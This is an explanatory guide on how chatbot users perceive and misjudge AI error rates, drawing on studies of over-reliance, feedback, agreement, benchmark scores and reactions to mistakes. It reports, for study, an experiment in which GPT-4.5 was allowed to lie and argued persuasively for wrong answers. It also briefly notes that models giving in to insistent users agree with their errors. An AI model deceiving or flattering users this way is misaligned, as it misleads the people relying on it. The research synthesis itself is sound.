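Computer-aided cancer detection is closer to a chatbot user's situation, because the person reading the scan gets advice that may be wrong. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 people without medical training looked for simulated cancers in mammograms. One image in ten contained a cancer, and a computer message was right about two-thirds of the time. People relied on the messages too much, missing more cancers and raising more false alarms when the messages were wrong. They missed fewer cancers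 when the message was definite and appeared only as an alert, with no message on the other images. By analogy, someone who reads a chatbot's answer before thinking about the question may find it harder to see what is missing.

A low-prevalence effect could make a user's H and F in a test differ from those in everyday use. Suppose the alert user's rates of 60% and 5% come from a test in which half of the answers were wrong, and that c rises by 0.4 once errors are rare again. In everyday use, the user would catch 44% of the wrong answers, object to 2% of the correct ones and report 4.1% of all answers as wrong. Putting the test's rates into the correction would then give a failure rate of −1.5%. A safer test mixes a few known errors into the user's ordinary work, at about the usual rate, and removes them before anybody acts on them.

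### What people catch in AI output

In the 2024 study that Zhao cites, Zhou and colleagues found that people often overlooked errors when checking models' answers to difficult questions. Later experiments also measured false alarms, which makes it possible to calculate d'.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one example, which consisted of a picture, a short description of a moral situation and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

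*EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of those ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, and they were better at catching large ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

| | Errors caught (H) | Sound output rejected (F) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step left out (Park and colleagues) | 39% | 16% | 0.75 |
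| Contradiction | 69% | 16% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 16% | 1.44 |
| Wrong rating (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 10% | 1.13 |

All four values of d' are below the alert user's 1.90. If 5% of answers were wrong, a user with the *EduPanel* experts' rates would object to 11.7% of all answers, and fewer than one in five of those objections would be justified. The user would also miss 56% of the errors. A user can therefore overestimate the failure rate while missing most of the failures, so finding that some of Mara's complaints are mistaken doesn't show that she has caught all the real errors.

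Missing steps were the hardest errors to catch, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common kind in the unedited reasoning of six models. Confident wording reduced the odds that a reader would flag an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but it did not significantly change how much readers agreed with the model or said they trusted it. People who agreed with the model's verdict also tended to flag fewer errors, perhaps because users check an answer less closely when it pleases them.

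Readers who know a subject can still miss some kinds of error. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts read AI answers to scholarly questions. They rarely noticed made-up citation details without prompting, and one noticed only because the mistake was in their own name. When the experts had a list of error types to look for, hallucinations were among the errors they identified most often. Mara might catch a wrong depreciation figure immediately but never check whether the ruling cited for it exists.

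An investigator who plants errors knows which answers are wrong, but those errors may not resemble the mistakes of today's models. Park and colleagues edited text from GPT-4V, now an old model, and moral judgements are harder to check than facts. Their participants also knew from the question that there might be an error. A better estimate for a current model would use its own mistakes. An expert would find them first, and ordinary users would then read the same answers without being told what to look for.

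### Warnings, advice and the design of the app

Laws and ethical guidelines often require a person to oversee AI in high-risk settings. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat this oversight as a signal detection problem, where the signals are inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) builds on their work and lists things that can stop a person from noticing the relevant cues, including a badly designed interface, too little time and a lack of training or motivation. Better information and more time might raise d', the person's ability to tell good answers from bad. A user who already has that ability but hardly ever objects might instead need to know how common errors are and how much harm they cause.

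The usual remedy is a warning that AI can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested something similar with 131 people, who sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone did the task once alone and once with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. Some participants were told to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

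The instructions didn't help. Sceptical participants followed 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the correct advice, compared with 46% and 86% for the others. If anything, the sceptical participants gained slightly less from correct advice. Only one of the four experiments had the expected result. Sorting images differs from reading a chatbot's answers, but Peters and Scharlau liken the instructions to chatbot disclaimers, which they doubt are effective. They also cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer did reduce over-reliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout.

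In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of respondents already thought that generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general statements that AI gets things wrong and preferred reminders to double-check the results, though some wanted to know how to do that. The survey measured what people liked, so it doesn't show whether those reminders would help anyone catch more errors.

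The way an app gives advice can change a person's criterion without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some got a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, some got only tools for exploring the evidence, and some got no help. Overall accuracy and d' didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who got recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without help. People who got only the tools had about the same criterion as people without help.

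In this experiment, a hit meant spotting a theme rather than an AI error, so the result doesn't show whether recommendations make people object to AI answers more or less often. It does show that an accuracy score can hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their criterion was no different, so we shouldn't assume that Mara's expertise protects her from her app's influence. However, Benk and Miller tested members of the public, and each person did only 20 trials.

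A model's errors can be easier to catch if it is less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows that, for this reason, a less accurate model can sometimes lead to better decisions. For example, model A might be right 75% of the time and more confident about a correct answer than a wrong one in 92% of comparisons, while model B is right 80% of the time but more confident about the correct answer in only 64% of comparisons. By the paper's formula, a person who is right 70% of the time alone, and who always knows when to prefer the model's answer given its confidence, would reach 86% accuracy with model A and 81% with model B.

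Real users don't weigh a model's confidence that well, but in an experiment with 110 people, Li and Steyvers confirmed that people made better decisions when the AI's confidence was more informative. The discrimination measure from the Princeton study therefore matters in practice, since a user could reasonably prefer a model with a lower benchmark score if its confidence shows which answers need checking.

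### When one hit rate isn't enough

The experiments show that some errors are easier to notice than others, which a single H doesn't capture. This difference can mislead users about whether a new model is better. Suppose 3% of an old model's answers contain an obvious error and 2% a plausible one, and a user catches 95% of obvious errors and 10% of plausible ones. Ignoring false alarms, the user notices errors in 3.05% of answers, an overall hit rate of 61%.

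A new model makes obvious errors in only 0.5% of its answers but still makes plausible ones in 2%. The user now notices errors in 0.675% of the answers. The true failure rate has halved, from 5% to 2.5%, but the rate of errors the user notices has fallen by 78%. The overall hit rate has dropped from 61% to 27%, even though the user is exactly as attentive as before. An investigator who kept using the old hit rate would estimate the new failure rate at 1.1%, less than half the true rate.

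Conversely, if a new version mostly fixes plausible errors, its benchmark score may rise by several points while the user notices almost no change.

Sensitivity also varies with subject and effort. Mara will have a different d' for tax questions than for travel plans, and both will probably fall when she is in a hurry. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they used AI to be quick and that checking was an extra step. But extra time doesn't always help. In the word-puzzle experiment, people who got no recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got a bare recommendation, and were no more accurate overall.

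People also don't always act on what they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's rating was wrong and 17% where it was right, although they had agreed with the wrong ratings much less. An investigator who counted only corrections would conclude that the experts could hardly tell wrong ratings from right ones. A better way to find out what Mara notices is to ask her to mark each answer as right or wrong, in her usual time and with her usual sources, and to calculate a separate hit rate for each kind of error that matters to her.

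## Check whether the user receives feedback on what was right

A user's hit rate covers only the errors they notice while reading. Users discover some other errors later, when a program crashes or a bank returns a payment, but never discover many of them. People who don't find out which answers were right may use a model for years without getting better at judging it. An investigator should ask what, if anything, could have shown the user that an answer was wrong.

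Mara's bookkeeping software rejects entries that don't balance, so she learns of those mistakes within minutes. If the model misreads a rule on deductions, she may find out only when the tax office examines the return two years later. Tom discovers a wrong train time on the day he travels, but he will probably never learn that there was a cheaper route.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that feedback on advice about money, diet or careers often arrives late. The outcome of a job application also depends on so much else that a rejection is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

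Rejecting an answer can also prevent feedback. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never sees how the applicant would have done. If Mara rejects a correct figure and uses her own, probably nobody will tell her that the model was right, and she will keep counting that answer as a failure.

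### Sort the tasks by what would reveal an error

An investigator can sort a user's tasks by their feedback in an hour or two:

1. Draw about 50 tasks at random from the user's chat history.
2. For each task, ask what would have revealed a wrong answer. Accept only something specific, such as a failed test, a rejected form or a colleague who reviews the work. "I would have noticed" is a claim about the user's hit rate.
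3. Estimate how long the error would take to surface and how many such errors in ten would ever do so.
4. Group the tasks by those two estimates.
5. Count an answer as a success only if most errors of its kind would have surfaced by now. Otherwise, count it as unknown.

Suppose Mara has asked 100 questions of three kinds, and the model got 20% of each kind wrong.

| Mara's questions | What would reveal an error | How soon | Share of errors revealed | Wrong answers | Errors revealed |
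|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sets of entries | The software rejects them | Minutes | 90% | 6 | 5.4 |
| 50 tax treatments | The tax office examines the return | Two years | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 explanations for clients | A client asks another accountant | Months | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |

Of the 20 wrong answers, Mara would eventually hear about six. Judging by this feedback alone, she would put the failure rate at 6% instead of 20%. She would also think the model was worst at bookkeeping entries, which account for 5.4 of the 6.3 errors revealed, even though its failure rate is the same for all three kinds of question. A model can therefore look worse at tasks where users get better feedback.

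For the same reason, a programmer whose tests catch every bug may sound much harsher about a model than a colleague who uses it to write strategy papers.

### Advisors that were always wrong

In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether people can learn, with and without feedback, how accurate a chatbot is. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

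Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, one at a time, and answered each again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, a helpful advisor always argued for the right answer, a mixed advisor did so half the time, and an unhelpful advisor never did. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how many people switched. Participants who received feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation.

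| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, a question they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, a question they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students, a question they were confidently right about | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3: students, a question they were confidently right about | No | 38% | | 48% |
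| 4: US adults online, a question they were confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | |

People with feedback followed the helpful advisor much more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people preferred the unhelpful advisor. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused the difference, because the researchers assigned feedback at random. They ran the first two experiments at different times, and the two groups of students might have differed in other ways.

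In the third experiment's final conversation, the advisor always argued for a wrong answer, so everyone who switched made a mistake. The mistake rate among people whose advisor had been unhelpful was 21% with feedback and 48% without it, while among people whose advisor had been helpful, it was 67% with feedback and 38% without it. A user who gets excellent feedback and has good reason to trust a model may therefore be more likely to accept its next error.

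What people said about an advisor didn't always match how much they followed its advice. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the unhelpful advisor in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed its advice on the final question. To find out how much Mara relies on a model, an investigator should look at what she did with its answers as well as what she says about them.

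Resisting individual errors didn't make people more sceptical of the advisor either. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with participants who received no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. By the fifth conversation, participants with the unhelpful advisor were still no less likely to follow it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to decide that the advisor was unreliable. Mara might similarly correct one answer after another without changing her opinion of the model.

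Tom's trust may never have depended on evidence. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5, acting as the AI advisor, changed people's minds in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before they knew anything about its record. Other participants acting as advisors did so in 50%. A helpful record later made a large difference for the AI but no significant difference for the human advisors. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems tends to start high and fall when people learn of errors. A user who never learns of any errors could keep trusting the system as much as they did at the start.

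These experiments are good evidence that people can fail to learn how accurate a model is, but poor evidence of how often real users do. Participants in the first three were students at a single US university, and nobody in any of the four earned more for a right answer. Everyone had five short conversations in one sitting, whereas Mara has had months. A model instructed to defend a false answer may also be more persuasive than one that makes an ordinary mistake. The fourth experiment gave every group feedback, so the failure to learn without feedback hasn't been replicated outside the student samples.

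### Agreement in place of feedback

People can sometimes judge an advisor without learning the right answers. Jones and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the years of historical events. An advisor supplied an estimate and a range for each event, and people came to rely more on better advisors even without explicit feedback.

Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested several clues that people might have used to judge an advisor. A range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the advisor has little idea. An estimate of 1450 for the signing of the US constitution shows ignorance, while 1778 is close enough to help someone who half knows the date remember it. A bare choice between two answers offers fewer clues of this kind, and a chatbot may be able to explain away an implausible answer.

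How often an advisor agrees with someone is another clue to how good it is. In each set of four opening conversations, Jones and colleagues had every advisor agree with the participant exactly twice, so participants couldn't use agreement to tell good advisors from bad ones. Real users can use it, and Lu and Yin's three experiments show that it may mislead them.

In the first, 301 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again, with a model's prediction to help them. Most people felt confident about the first 20 cases. The majority was right about 14 of them and wrong about six. Lu and Yin created three sets of model predictions that were equally accurate but agreed with the majority to different degrees.

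The majority was right on 14 of the 20 cases. One model agreed with the majority on all 20, so it was also right on 14. Another agreed on only eight, all of which the majority had right. It disagreed on the six cases the majority had wrong and on six the majority had right, so it too was right on 14. The third model agreed on 14 cases and had the same accuracy.

Nobody learned which predictions were correct. People whose model always agreed with them rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable than people whose model agreed least rated theirs. On ten harder cases, where all three models made identical predictions, the first group also followed their model more often, even when it was wrong.

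Judging a model by agreement isn't unreasonable. Suppose that on two-choice questions a user is right with probability u and a model with probability m. If their errors are independent,

P(agree) = um + (1 − u)(1 − m)

A user who is right on 90% of confident answers will agree with a 95% accurate model 86% of the time and with a 70% accurate model 66% of the time, so agreement identifies the better model. But if the user is right only 55% of the time, the figures are 54.5% and 52%, which are almost impossible to tell apart. In the studies by Jones and colleagues, people were right on 55% of the answers in which they were at least 90% confident. Those questions were unusually hard, but the result shows that confidence is not always a good guide to accuracy.

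A user who judges models by how often they agree with her can even favour the worse model, if it makes the same mistakes she does. Say Mara has 100 tax questions that she is sure about, but she is wrong on ten because a rule has changed. Model A was trained on documents from before the change and makes the same ten mistakes. Model B gets all 100 right. Mara agrees with model A every time and with model B 90 times. Without feedback, she would estimate model A's accuracy at 100% and model B's at 90%, which is the reverse of their actual accuracy.

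Users and models are quite likely to share a mistake if it is a common misconception, since it will also appear in the text that models learn from. A model that gives in when a user insists will also agree with users who are wrong. To test whether Mara is using agreement as a substitute for feedback, an investigator can ask her to answer some questions before she sees the model's answers, and then have an expert grade both. If her verdict on the model matches how often they agreed, but the expert finds that the model's accuracy is very different, she has probably been relying on agreement.

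In their second experiment, Lu and Yin told people the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, but not which individual answers were right. People relied more on the model with the higher accuracy, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a significant effect.

The third experiment, again without feedback, varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements reduced reliance on the model if people had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt sure about, but had no significant effect if most of the agreement was on cases they felt unsure about. Similarly, someone who mainly asks a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects may not become much more cautious after the one answer they know is wrong. However, predicting the outcome of a date is very different from asking a chatbot for advice, and Lu and Yin had to exclude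 about a quarter of the participants in this experiment to make the groups comparable.

### A published score against 20 results

A user who has seen a model's benchmark score and then tries the model has to reconcile the score with the accuracy they observe. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied a similar situation. In the first of its three experiments, 1,994 participants predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. The researchers told some participants that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and gave the others no accuracy figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

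Before that screen, people switched to the model's answer more often when its stated accuracy was high. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation between people in how often they switched. It still had an effect after the screen, but explained only about 1.4% of the variation.

In a second experiment, whether the researchers had described a model as 60% or 90% accurate made no detectable difference after people had seen it get 55% right. In a third, which compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated figure still had an effect at every level of observed accuracy. Observed accuracy mattered whichever figure people had heard.

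Whether people were right to put so much weight on 20 results depends on what those results were. If the model got 16 of the 20 right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy is 58% to 92%, so a stated accuracy of 60%, 70% or 90% could be correct. If it got 11 right, the interval is 34% to 74%, which is good reason to doubt a stated 90% on tasks like these. Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly distrust an accurate model because it did badly on the first few tasks they saw.

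People in the first experiment generally followed the model more after the feedback, even when they had expected 95% accuracy and saw 80%. Yin and colleagues think participants were comparing the model with themselves, since only 3.4% had matched or beaten it. Mara and Tom could each make the same comparison by answering a set of questions unaided and then seeing their own score next to the model's. If they get 30% of the questions wrong and the model gets 15% wrong, they may see its errors differently.

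The experiment was easier than real life in one respect, because everyone received a complete and correct count, while Mara has only her memory and whatever errors have surfaced. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added the model's confidence in each prediction to a similar experiment. Whether people followed the model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence, and the researchers worried that people relied too much on accuracy observed over so few trials.

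Explaining the published score better may not solve the problem. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand a system's accuracy but didn't necessarily improve how they relied on it. Results on Mara's own questions are probably a better place to start than another explanation of what 95% means.

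### Time saved and the missing comparison

Users often judge a model by how much time it saves, but someone who gets excellent feedback on its errors may get none on the time saved. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

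Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. After completing 246 tasks, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The programmers did get feedback on their code, because another developer usually reviewed it before it went into the project. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Suppose a task took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. A programmer who believes AI saved 20% of the time must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it, and doing the task with AI can't show them that this is wrong.

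Random assignment supplies the missing comparison as an average:

change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

No task appears in both groups, but the coin toss makes the groups similar on average. The researchers also adjusted for how long the programmers had expected each task to take.

The result applies to the tasks that programmers chose to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended tasks where AI might have helped more. They found the slowdown plausible for the earlier models but much harder to believe for newer ones.

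METR, where Becker and colleagues did their study, began a larger one in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten programmers who returned, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time.

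METR considers these figures weak evidence and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Some programmers worked on other things while an AI agent ran, so their recorded times were hard to interpret.

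The two studies together give no reason to tell a programmer today that AI is slowing them down. In early 2025, the programmers were wrong on average to believe that AI saved them time, but a similar belief may well be right with later tools. In either year, their confidence would have been poor evidence that AI helped them. The comparison that could settle the question is also becoming harder to make, because fewer people are willing to work without AI.

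Priya could run a small version of the trial on her own work. She would list her tasks, estimate how long each should take, toss a coin to decide whether to use AI on each one, and finish them all either way. With 40 tasks that varied as much as those in the 2025 trial, her confidence interval would be roughly two and a half times as wide as the trial's, or about 90 percentage points. She could detect only a very large effect, so a team that pooled its tasks would learn much more than she would alone.

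## Check how much the user concludes from a visible mistake

A user who gives up on a model after learning that one answer was wrong may be overreacting, or may be responding sensibly to an informative mistake. To tell which, an investigator can start by calculating how far a single error should lower the user's estimate of the model's reliability.

Suppose Mara expects the model to succeed on 95% of her tasks, and her evidence for this is worth 100 past tasks, 95 of them successful. A Beta(95, 5) distribution describes that belief. Each new success adds one to the first number, each new failure adds one to the second, and the estimate is the first number divided by the total. After one failure it is

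95 / (95 + 6) = 94.1%

One failure should therefore lower the estimate by about one percentage point. One success would raise it by only 0.05 points, so it would take 19 successes in a row to bring the estimate back to 95%.

The size of the shift depends on how much her earlier evidence is worth.

| Earlier evidence for 95% | Estimate after one failure | Estimate after 3 failures in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
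| Worth 10 tasks | 86.4% | 88.3% |
| Worth 100 tasks | 94.1% | 93.3% |
| Worth 1,000 tasks | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The publisher tested 1,000 tasks, but the last row applies to Mara only if her questions are like the benchmark's. In the earlier beta-binomial example, users' failure rates varied around an average of 5%. However precisely that average was measured, it counted only as much as 10 of a user's own tasks as evidence about that user's failure rate. A new user in that position whose first task failed would be right to lower their estimate of the model's reliability from 95% to 86%.

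An investigator can also work backwards by asking what success rate the user expected before the mistake and what they expect now. If one failure took the estimate from m to q, then

value of the earlier evidence, in tasks = q / (m − q)

If one mistake lowers a user's estimate of a model's reliability from 95% to 80%, the user was giving the earlier estimate only as much weight as about five tasks (0.80 / 0.15). That could be reasonable for someone who had seen only a published score, but it is much harder to justify for someone who has already checked 300 answers of the same kind and found 285 correct.

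Users sometimes abandon a model after only a small change in their estimate of its reliability. If a wrong answer harms Mara 17 times as much as a right one helps her, the model is worth using only when its success rate is above 17/18, or 94.4%. If her estimate drops from 95% to 94.1%, a change of less than one point, that is enough to make her stop.

### Mistakes that reveal a whole class of failures

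The calculation so far treats all tasks as interchangeable, and a larger shift can be rational when they aren't. Suppose the model either handles depreciation properly, in which case it gets 99% of those questions right, or has a fault that makes it get all of them wrong. Mara thinks there is a 4% chance of the fault, so she expects it to get 0.96 × 99% = 95% of depreciation questions right. Then it gets one wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fault is now

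0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01) = 81%

Her estimate for the next depreciation question should fall from 95% to 19%. If one in ten of her questions is about depreciation and the fault affects nothing else, her overall estimate should fall from 95% to 87%.

She can check this easily by asking a second depreciation question. A correct answer would rule out the fault, and another wrong one would make it almost certain.

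Mistakes that share a cause justify the biggest revisions to a user's estimate of a model's reliability. A model that uses last year's tax rates will fail every question that depends on them, and a model that misreads one scanned invoice may misread them all. If the model is erratic, like the one that failed any task 10% of the time, a failure on one question is weak evidence about any other. Before deciding that Mara has overreacted, an investigator should ask her what she thinks caused the error.

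### Losing confidence in an algorithm

People may also judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, people used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they predicted where US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

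In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to see how accurate the model's forecasts had been, how accurate a human's had been, both, or neither. In the remaining study, everyone saw both. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else. In the first study, participants earned $1 for each of ten forecasts that was within five percentiles of the truth.

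The model was more accurate every time. The human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% more for the airlines. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83% saw that the model was more accurate. That 83% were also less likely to bet on it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in one of the four comparisons.

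Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human made larger errors.

Some of this loss of confidence was justified, because people had expected far too much at first. In the largest study, people who had seen no results thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. People who had seen its results estimated about 15, which was still too high. Their estimates for themselves also fell once they saw their own results, from about 17 states to 8, when the true figure was about two. On this measure, people learned from both the model's mistakes and their own, but they were wrong to bet on the worse forecaster.

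Mara can therefore overestimate a model's reliability and still be wrong to stop using it. If the model gets 5% of figures wrong and she gets 10% wrong herself, she will make more mistakes without it. An investigator should ask what she does instead of using the model, and measure the error rate of that too.

Participants had to rely on one forecaster for every prediction that counted, whereas a chatbot user can rely on the model for some tasks and check its answers on others. Dietvorst and colleagues also note that they didn't test an algorithm many times more accurate than people. They add that many participants stayed with the model after seeing it err.

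### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off the true weight. The researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average of other people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

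They measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would raise the guess by 9 pounds after advice from the algorithm and by 6 after advice from other people. People also gave more weight to algorithms when forecasting the popularity of songs and judging whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers predicted the reverse.

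The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues gave people advice without showing them the algorithm's past errors, and they note that participants in the earlier studies who had seen no results chose the algorithm more often than the human. Together, the experiments suggest that many people start out favouring an algorithm and turn against it when they see it fail. However, Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

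National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than members of the public, which made their forecasts less accurate. Mara's tax expertise helps her spot errors, but it might also lead her to discount good answers.

Later reviews find that the preference depends heavily on the situation. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personalisation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that the aversion is changing quickly and is often a product of how researchers study it. Most of this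 evidence concerns whether people prefer AI or humans in general, so it doesn't show how they react to a particular error.

How people react to a visible mistake may depend on who they expect to do the job. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people. Participants who had read that humans conventionally made such decisions judged algorithms' errors more harshly than identical human errors.

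### Reactions to errors by generative AI

Most of the classic experiments used statistical forecasts, and newer ones with generative AI have found less aversion to algorithms. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

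Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of visible mistakes directly in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would write their own prompts and earn 50 cents for each success.

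The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool's success rate had been exactly the same on the new diagrams, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. The bids fell by 6 cents, compared with 20 in this simple calculation.

Under the beta calculation, four extra failures in ten tasks should lower a person's estimate by 4 / (n + 10), where n is the number of tasks their earlier evidence is worth. Bids fell by 6 cents, or 12% of the reward, which makes n about 23. Participants bid as though they had already seen the tool do about 23 tasks, so there is no sign that they overreacted to a few mistakes. The estimate of n is rough because the bids also reflect people's dislike of risk and doubts about their own prompts.

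Anthis and colleagues didn't compare the tool with a human, so they couldn't test whether people would forgive a person more readily. Jones and colleagues included human advisors in their GPT-5 experiment, and an advisor's record made a significant difference only when the advisor was an AI. This result is close to the original finding, but with a much newer system.

### What one answer implies about another

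Users also have to guess which other tasks a mistake is relevant to. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies these guesses. It uses the term "human generalisation function" for how people get from a model's answer on one question to a belief about how it will do on another.

Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Then they saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to matter.

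People reacted more often to failures than to successes. A program trained on the judgements estimated that the average chance of someone changing their belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Some asymmetry is reasonable when people expect a model to succeed, as the beta calculation shows.

These generalisations can make a better model worse for its user. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The table adds 100 questions of each type to their example.

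| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 right | 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 right | 100 right |
| Benchmark score on all 300 | 33% | 67% |
| What the user gives it | Arithmetic only | All 300 questions |
| Success rate the user gets | 100% | 67% |

The user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic. After seeing the second handle advanced calculus, the user assumes it can do all mathematics. The second model matches or beats the first on every type of question, yet a third of its answers are wrong, while all of the first model's are right. It gives the user 100 more right answers than the first, but also 100 wrong ones. The user is worse off with it if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

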